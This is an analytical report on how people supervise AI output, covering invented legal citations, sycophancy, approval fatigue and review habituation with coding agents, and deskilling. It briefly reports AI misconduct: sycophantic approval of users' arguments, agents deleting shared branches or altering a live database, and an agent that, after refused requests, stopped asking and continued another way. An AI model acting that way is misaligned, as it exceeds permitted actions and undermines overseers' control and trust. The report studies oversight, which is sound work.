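A second assistant can catch some of the first one's errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and a model had to choose which of several statements described what that case had decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right statement with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none". Six ordinary language models still chose a statement in 38% to 86% of these passages, and in one example all six chose the same wrong statement.

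Demir then paired the most accurate of the six with a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting an answer only when both models agreed halved the number of wrong citations. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would seldom have picked the same wrong statement, and the reduction would have been much larger. The method also requires a person to look at every passage on which the models disagree. The most cautious decision model answered "none" for 26% of the passages that contained the right statement.

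Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers by planting errors in excerpts from legal briefs. The best system, GPT-5 with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of the errors it reported were real. It was good at spotting citations to cases that did not exist but found only about half of the wrong page references.

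About a quarter of the citations in that test contained an error. In a real brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. False alarms may be acceptable if the lawyer uses the checker to decide what to look up, but it is dangerous for her to assume that unflagged citations are correct, because the checker missed about one error in six.

### Asking again and hiding one's own opinion

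Some users check an answer by rephrasing the question or asking it again in a new chat, which can expose made-up details. If the assistant gives two different names for the same court case, at least one is wrong. But getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right, because a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Users can also keep asking until they get an answer they like.

Asking the same assistant to confirm its own answer can go badly wrong, as it did in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations widely known. Two New York lawyers had filed at least six nonexistent decisions. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the decisions when challenged and sent the court what they presented as copies. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, and they contained more false citations.

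Sycophancy calls for a different workaround because the user's own wording helps produce the error. It is also easy to miss. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study noticed it only because of the study's surveys.

Users can get more informative feedback, though less praise, by withholding their own opinion. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that her argument is sound. When she presents it as her own, the assistant approves 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, so its approval should raise her estimate only to 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). If she asks neutrally and it approves 85% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, its approval should raise her estimate to 68%.

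These rates are invented, but the lawyer can test her own assistant. She can open two new chats with memory turned off and present the same argument as hers in one and as her opponent's in the other. If the assistant approves of the argument only when she presents it as hers, she should ignore its verdict and check its reasons against the law. Presenting every argument as her opponent's would not solve the problem, because the assistant may then find fault with good ones.

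### Keeping the assistant away from some tasks

The simplest workaround is to avoid using the assistant where errors matter. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants used chatbots for brainstorming and polishing text but not for their studies. One participant had gone back to googling for information. Another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

Users who withhold a task from an AI assistant avoid any harm from accepting its errors on that task. They can still be harmed by their own mistakes or by errors in another source. As one participant remarked, "Google is not always right either". Withholding tasks also protects users only from faults they know about. A lawyer who doesn't use her assistant for legal research but has it summarize witness statements could still be misled by a summary that leaves out the word "not".

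Such rules may not last either. Requests for a diagnosis have risen, which suggests that more people are bringing health questions to AI systems, including some who may once have avoided doing so.

### Invented cases in court filings

Some lawyers still file citations invented by AI assistants, even though newspapers have covered the problem since 2023, lawyers can look up a case within minutes, and courts punish those who don't. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls hoping that the first scandal would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", and calls that assumption naive. When he wrote this in May 2025, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin contained 116 cases, 20 of them from that month.

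Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the database had grown to 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026. Demir, apparently using the same database, gives a slightly later count of 2,203. Of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. An April 2026 count in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also included 16 judges among the filers.

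| Year | American cases involving lawyers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 2024 | 14 | about 1 |
| 2025 | 207 | about 17 |
| 2026, to October 10 | 361 | about 39 |

A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, but most penalties are much lighter. Of the 587 lawyer cases, Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. If lawyers respond to penalties as drivers do, the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows, matters more than the size of the fine.

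Models invent legal citations less often than they did at the time of the first scandal. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations, the best GPT-4o version 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 6.57%. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of cases grew about fiftyfold, while the rate of invention fell to about a quarter of its starting level. This would happen if careless lawyers checked less as the models improved, enough to cancel out the improvement, or if many more lawyers started using AI.

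The kind of error has also changed. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counts, a filer cited a real authority for something it does not support. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Lawyers may have adapted only to the best-known flaw, invented cases, by checking that a case exists but not reading it. Research tools that retrieve real cases could also have caused the change.

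### Why a list of failures does not give a failure rate

Reporters often take the growing list as proof that warnings and fines have failed. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), for example, observes that the fines against the lawyers of one well-known businessman don't seem to have had much effect as a cautionary tale. The list can't establish this, because the number of cases on it is a product of several factors:

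listed cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a false citation that the filer missed × share of those that a court noticed and discussed × share of those decisions that the database found

The length of a list of court filings with false AI-generated citations depends on how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file, how often they let false citations through, and how often judges notice. Only the second factor measures carelessness, and even that depends partly on how often the model is wrong. If lawyers file ten times as many AI-assisted documents, let false citations through half as often, and face judges who are twice as likely to notice, the list grows tenfold (10 × ½ × 2) although the lawyers have become more careful.

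We can't calculate the rate of false citations from the list of cases without knowing how many AI-assisted filings there were. The 361 listed cases would be 1% of the total if American lawyers filed 36,100 such documents in 2026, but only 0.01% if they filed 3.6 million. Both figures would also leave out false citations that no court noticed.

Charlotin's database probably omits many fake citations. He includes a case only if a court has addressed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and he states that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear in the commercial database Westlaw. The count also depends on Charlotin keeping up with new cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked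 Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that he was adding two or three cases a day in September and five or six in December, and was getting tired of it.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers from the database and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers may be more careless, may have no colleague to catch the mistake, or may simply file most of the documents in the kinds of dispute where these cases arise.

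The closest thing to a count of AI-assisted filings covers people without lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched 12,842 federal complaints from two categories of case for features typical of AI-written prose, such as sentences of even length. After subtracting the share that already looked this way before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of freely drafted complaints since its release show signs of AI drafting. The method misses anyone who edited the text well. Dividing Charlotin's cases by this estimate would not give a valid rate, because the database also covers state courts and later filings such as motions.

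Cohen-Sasson found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it, though other causes may have contributed. Complaints that looked AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. More filings with more citations in each would increase the number of false citations even if nobody became less careful.

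The list establishes a minimum. Hundreds of American lawyers a year still file false citations after three years of publicity, and the true number can only be higher. To learn the rate, researchers would have to sample filings at random, not just those that drew complaints, and look up every citation. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of 2,000 would turn up about 20, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. A matching sample from before 2022 would show how many false citations lawyers produced without AI. Researchers could also ask the sampled lawyers in confidence whether they had used AI and what they had checked, which would let them estimate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations.

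## How developers supervise coding agents as they gain experience

Court records show only the errors that a judge noticed, but usage logs from coding agents can show much more. A coding agent is an AI system that works on software largely by itself, reading and editing files, running commands and testing the result while a developer watches or does something else. The company behind the agent can log when users approve, refuse or interrupt its work, and see how this changes over hundreds of sessions.

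### The approval prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally stopped by default before running a command or changing a file and showed the developer the proposed action. The developer could approve it, refuse it, tell the agent not to ask about such commands again, or turn the prompts off altogether.

Approval prompts exist because an agent can do damage that doesn't show up in the code it delivers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own work. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Reading each prompt is a way to check what the agent is doing, but a busy developer may have to do it dozens or hundreds of times a day. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve,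 which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's messages, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

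Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users review and approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have stopped giving many nearly worthless approvals and focus their supervision on the moments when it is needed.

Experienced users may instead have simply relaxed their supervision, and the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they would interrupt more often even if they caught exactly as many errors as before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too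 much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections rose only from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would give them more to correct.

The averages also don't show that the same people changed. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had run about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been happy to approve everything from the start. The interruptions could also have come mostly from sessions without automatic approval.

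Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent improving and needing less help. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent deleted something along the way.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know what went wrong in each session, including whatever the user missed.

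| Measurement | If supervision is better aimed | If users have relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that users stop | steady or rising with experience | falling |
| Time from the first wrong step to the interruption | short | growing |
| Interruptions under automatic approval | mostly on turns that go wrong | little related to errors |
| Faults found later, for tasks of equal difficulty | no more than before | more |

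Researchers would also have to follow the same people over time. Jellyfish Research has combined Claude Code logs with productivity records from GitHub, the site where many developers store and review code. Combining the same data could show whether teams reverse or repair an agent's changes more often when the agent worked under automatic approval.

Even an attentive user can't interrupt a command that finishes in a fraction of a second. The user can usually repair the damage, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. A person or a safeguard has to stop harmful irreversible actions before they start.

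### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped having Claude Code ask for permission by default for most individual subscribers and teams, and used an automated check for approvals instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent can submit before it starts work.

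The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 97% of the commands were fine, someone who read every one would approve 97%. Like the lawyers' overall rate of reliance, the approval rate doesn't show whether people accepted the right items. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 93%, so the refusal rate may have more than halved, either because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands or because people were reading less.

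The rate also excludes prompts that users had disabled. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some of these commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed nearly any command.

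### One dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people approve a harmful command, since this is what matters for safety. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

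143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its product when it published these figures, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no code or customers to lose. Approving a risky command in a throwaway environment can be sensible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but people guarding their own work would probably still catch more than 13.6%.

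The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%, because it was the same early and late. Habituation is the obvious explanation, and it is consistent with the Tesla drivers who learned to dismiss a reminder without looking up. Part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts and may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50. A study could settle this by assigning the dangerous prompt's position at random and counting every tester.

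In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

If the catch rate is anywhere near this low, a user who turns the prompts off loses little protection. A tired user who still has prompts would approve about 95 of 100 dangerous commands, and without prompts all 100 would run. If she stopped about five of those by watching the agent, she would be as safe as before. So experienced users may well have relaxed without doing much harm, because fatigue had already removed most of the protection the prompts gave.

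Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures don't show the risk per session, because they don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

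### Why plans get more attention than prompts

People who barely glance at commands send back two plans in five, partly because reading a plan is more likely to reveal a problem. At these rates, a developer finds something to reject in every second or third plan but in only one of every 33 approval prompts for commands, and truly dangerous commands are much rarer. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, she spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she meets. That is too long if the worst outcome is an hour of lost work, but well worth it if a customer database could be deleted, though her customers would bear much of that loss.

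Plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do; some reports involved both. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

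Refusing a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't done any work yet, and the user can say what she wants instead. Refusing a command interrupts a job, and the agent may try to do the same thing another way. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. Another complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the point of working faster.

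A plan also shows developers whether the agent has understood them, which is what they care about most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers catch dangerous steps. Many of those who rejected a plan may just have preferred a different design, and nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in a plan to see who notices.

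The natural remedy is for agents to ask less often and at better moments, which experienced developers seem to want. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, 11 of 21 respondents preferred check-ins at key milestones. Having users write rules in advance has worked less well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approving each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted, and that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

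### Seven months of code review

Developers have another chance to catch errors when they review the finished code. On GitHub, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

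| Per review | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either.

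Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer may also leave few comments because she read the code carefully and found little wrong with it. Improvements in the agents would produce the same changes in every row of the table, and the main agents all received updates that year. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. Yu and colleagues try to separate a reviewer's experience from the passing of time and find that experience matters more, but they do this within each person's record, where the two rise together.

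They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, which is needed to tell whether the lighter review was justified. Experts could look for bugs in a sample of approved changes, without knowing whether each came early or late in the reviewer's record. If the late changes contained at least as many bugs as the early ones, the agents' improvement couldn't justify the lighter review.

Supervision also varies with developers' experience in the project, which is separate from their experience with an agent. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core developers with occasional contributors across 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents. Core developers reviewed more deeply, while occasional contributors tended to merge changes before all checks were complete.

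### What developers say about trust and checking

Developers most often say they trust an agent when they can check its work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it even for important decisions at work. These results aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the answer options changed, although Stack Overflow reports that 87% have some degree of trust and calls this a huge increase. The 2025 question was about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and according to ADTmag (2026), 46% of respondents distrusted it and 33% trusted it. A developer who tests all AI code because they distrust it would count as distrusting in 2025 but trusting in 2026.

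Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They are limiting their use of AI to work where errors are easy to see or fix, although the value of the work they delegate is growing.

Two surveys suggest that developers have trouble keeping up with checking AI-generated code, but companies that sell code checking paid for both. Sonar found that 96% of over 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, while only 48% always verified it before committing it to the project's record. As with the surveys of office workers, "always" is a strict standard. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 26% were very confident that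 they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. In 47% of cases, their organizations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, so an agent could miss a bug because of the same misunderstanding that led it to write the bug.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful with permission prompts than the tester study suggests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar.

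Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. These combined figures overstate how common the habit is, since the share for any single kind of action ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. But developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with extra safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without a close look. This counts against the idea that experienced users are simply moving their attention to where it is more useful.

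Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably both hear of more problems and approve more prompts without reading them closely. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from a paid online sample, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the submissions because they were duplicates, came from bots, or were incomplete or too hasty. Logs showing what such developers approved and what the commands then did would be much better evidence.

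## What users hand over, and which skills they keep

A developer who stops reading permission prompts is checking less, and she may also start giving the agent jobs she used to keep for herself, much as a driver with better brakes may go faster. Handing over those jobs increases the possible harm even if she checks each one as carefully as before. If she stops doing them herself, she may also lose the skill she needs to check them.

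### Larger jobs for coding agents

Between October 2025 and April 2026, people seem to have given Claude Code more valuable work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people in that period. A model classified the sessions from their transcripts. The estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

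Anthropic estimated the value of the work in each session by asking what it would cost on a freelance marketplace, and calibrated the answers against real job postings. It calls the estimates coarse and uses them to compare tasks over time, not as dollar amounts. A constant error would not affect the trend. But if newer models write longer and more polished output, the same job could look more expensive in April than in October.

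A job's price mostly reflects how much skilled time it takes, so it is a poor measure of the harm a mistake could do. For example, an error in a $3,000 marketing site might break a page, while an error in a $50, one-line change to a program that calculates hospital doses could kill someone. The growth in deploying and running software is a better sign of rising stakes, since some of that work involves systems people already use.

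The falling share of repair work is also hard to interpret. The agent may be writing fewer bugs, or fixing them in the session where they arise. Other work may also have grown faster than repair work. If the total doubled from 100 sessions to 200, for example, repair sessions would have increased from 33 to 38 even though their share fell.

A change in who uses the agent could produce the same rise in value. The data contain only about 1.7 sessions per person, so any comparison over time is mostly between different people. Suppose hobbyists bring jobs worth $50 and professionals bring jobs worth $150. If hobbyists account for 60% of sessions in October and 36% in April, the average rises from $90 to $114, or 27%, even though no one has handed over a more valuable job than before.

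The value per session rose by about 43% for building, 34% for operating and 32% for fixing, so a shift toward higher-value kinds of work can't be the main explanation for the overall rise. But the people doing each kind of work may still have changed. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law, and a lawyer who automates contract review may bring high-value jobs from her first day. Sessions may also contain more work than they used to. If the agent now finishes in one session what used to take two, the value per session doubles even though the user hands over the same job.

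Some people do say they are taking on work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, of whom 36.9% described such work and 45% described doing familiar work faster. Choudhuri asked what AI had newly made possible, so the answers don't show how much of the developers' time the new work takes. Even a small amount matters, because developers are least able to judge the results of these tasks.

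In Anthropic's data, novices recovered less often than experts when a session ran into trouble. They reached success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. Novices also abandoned 19% of them, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. The gap may be exaggerated, because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make its user look more expert. An abandoned session probably does little harm. A novice is in more danger when the code appears to work but has a flaw she can't see.

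### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Some checks take little skill. A lawyer doesn't need to know much law to look up whether a case cited by an AI assistant exists, but she needs judgment built up by reading cases herself to decide whether it supports her argument.

The best-known evidence that such judgment can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients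 they examined without the system. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop also coincided with a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have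 shown whether the doctors were rushing.

Most of the drop came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Doctors with an unusually high rate in one period tend to have a rate closer to average in the next, with or without AI.

The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the main result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that this fall was not statistically significant, as it should have been if the doctors had really lost skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number varies so much between patients that the study was too small to confirm the change. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring, though these were rare.

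In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar system. The Norwegian figures in the table are for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only changes within a row are comparable.

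| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was gone) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was gone) |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, because doctors who have AI on some days may look less carefully on the others and recover once AI is gone. Even a temporary drop would harm the patients they examine without AI in the meantime. The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues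 cite, found that unaided detection did not decline, but practice could have hidden a loss there too.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare their aided and unaided work will overstate AI's benefit. Within the same three months in Poland, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of about 3 points. But the rate before AI arrived was 28.4%, about 3 points higher than the later rate with AI. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, because their unaided doctors were also using AI on other patients.

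### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on learning give clearer results, though they test whether people acquire a skill, not whether experts lose one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. Participants practiced either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that had the solutions, and then everyone attempted three more problems without help. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, and those who had practiced alone solved 77%. In reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

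How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did without it. In the same fractions experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had practiced alone. The groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated ones may have preferred hints. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. Some may have tried less hard because they had just lost a tool that did the work for them.

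Studies of students found a similar contrast. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those given unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practicing mathematics did 48% better in practice than the others but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced this harm. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites a study in which undergraduates who used an AI tutor built for specific physics lessons scored higher on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class.

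Debugging is one of the most important skills for people who supervise coding agents. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks with a programming library they had never used. The half who had an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward, with the largest gap on debugging questions. Those without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug. Among those with the assistant, people who asked conceptual questions or wanted explanations along with the code averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40%. These groups had only two to seven people each.

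People may also fail to understand code they nominally wrote. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users met more requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the agent's users did only slightly better, although they had started with better code. Students preferred the agent even though they said they understood less, so an assistant's developer can't rely on complaints to reveal this problem.

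Using AI can also improve how well people work without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital in which 576 medical novices were taught to recognize lung cancer on CT scans. In the second experiment, one group had an AI system's help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. That group got 87.7% of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8% for people who worked alone throughout.

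The system in this experiment marked the suspicious spot, measured its features and estimated the probability of cancer, but the novices could still see the whole scan and had to make the diagnosis themselves. A cash prize for the top 3% gave them a reason to try. They accepted 86% of the system's right diagnoses and only 24% of its wrong ones, so they were not just copying. By contrast, someone who pastes in a chatbot's code can skip the problem altogether.

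This suggests that people keep learning if they still have to work on the problem themselves, though the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the kind of AI system used. Two correlational studies fit this explanation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who often explained their reasoning to an AI system while playing a game later played better without it than people who had never had its help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower skill growth, except among those who had made the rosters of elite contests.

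### Measuring exposure and skill

To see whether users are handing over higher-stakes tasks, a developer should follow the same people for some weeks before and after a release. The log should record the kind of work in each task, whether a mistake could be reversed, and who would bear the loss. The people or models that rate the stakes should not know which version did the task. If a random half of users get the new version first, the developer can compare the halves to separate the effect of the release from seasonal changes and other news. The log won't cover what people do outside the product, so the developer should also ask them which tasks they still keep for themselves.

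Usage logs are much less useful for measuring skill because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, they mostly record people using abilities they already have rather than showing whether they are gaining new ones. Performance with an assistant can also be a misleading measure of skill. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI did worse alone afterward than their assisted performance suggested, while people who hadn't used it did slightly better than expected.

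Users therefore need regular tests without the assistant, starting before they first get it. A hospital can turn its system off on random days, as the Polish centers did, and a law firm can have its lawyers review a sample brief alone every few months. The tests should include planted errors, since finding someone else's mistake is the skill that protects clients. A comparison group that never uses the assistant would show how much people improve or decline without it. Testing users soon after the assistant is removed and again some weeks later would help distinguish a change of habit from a lasting loss of skill.

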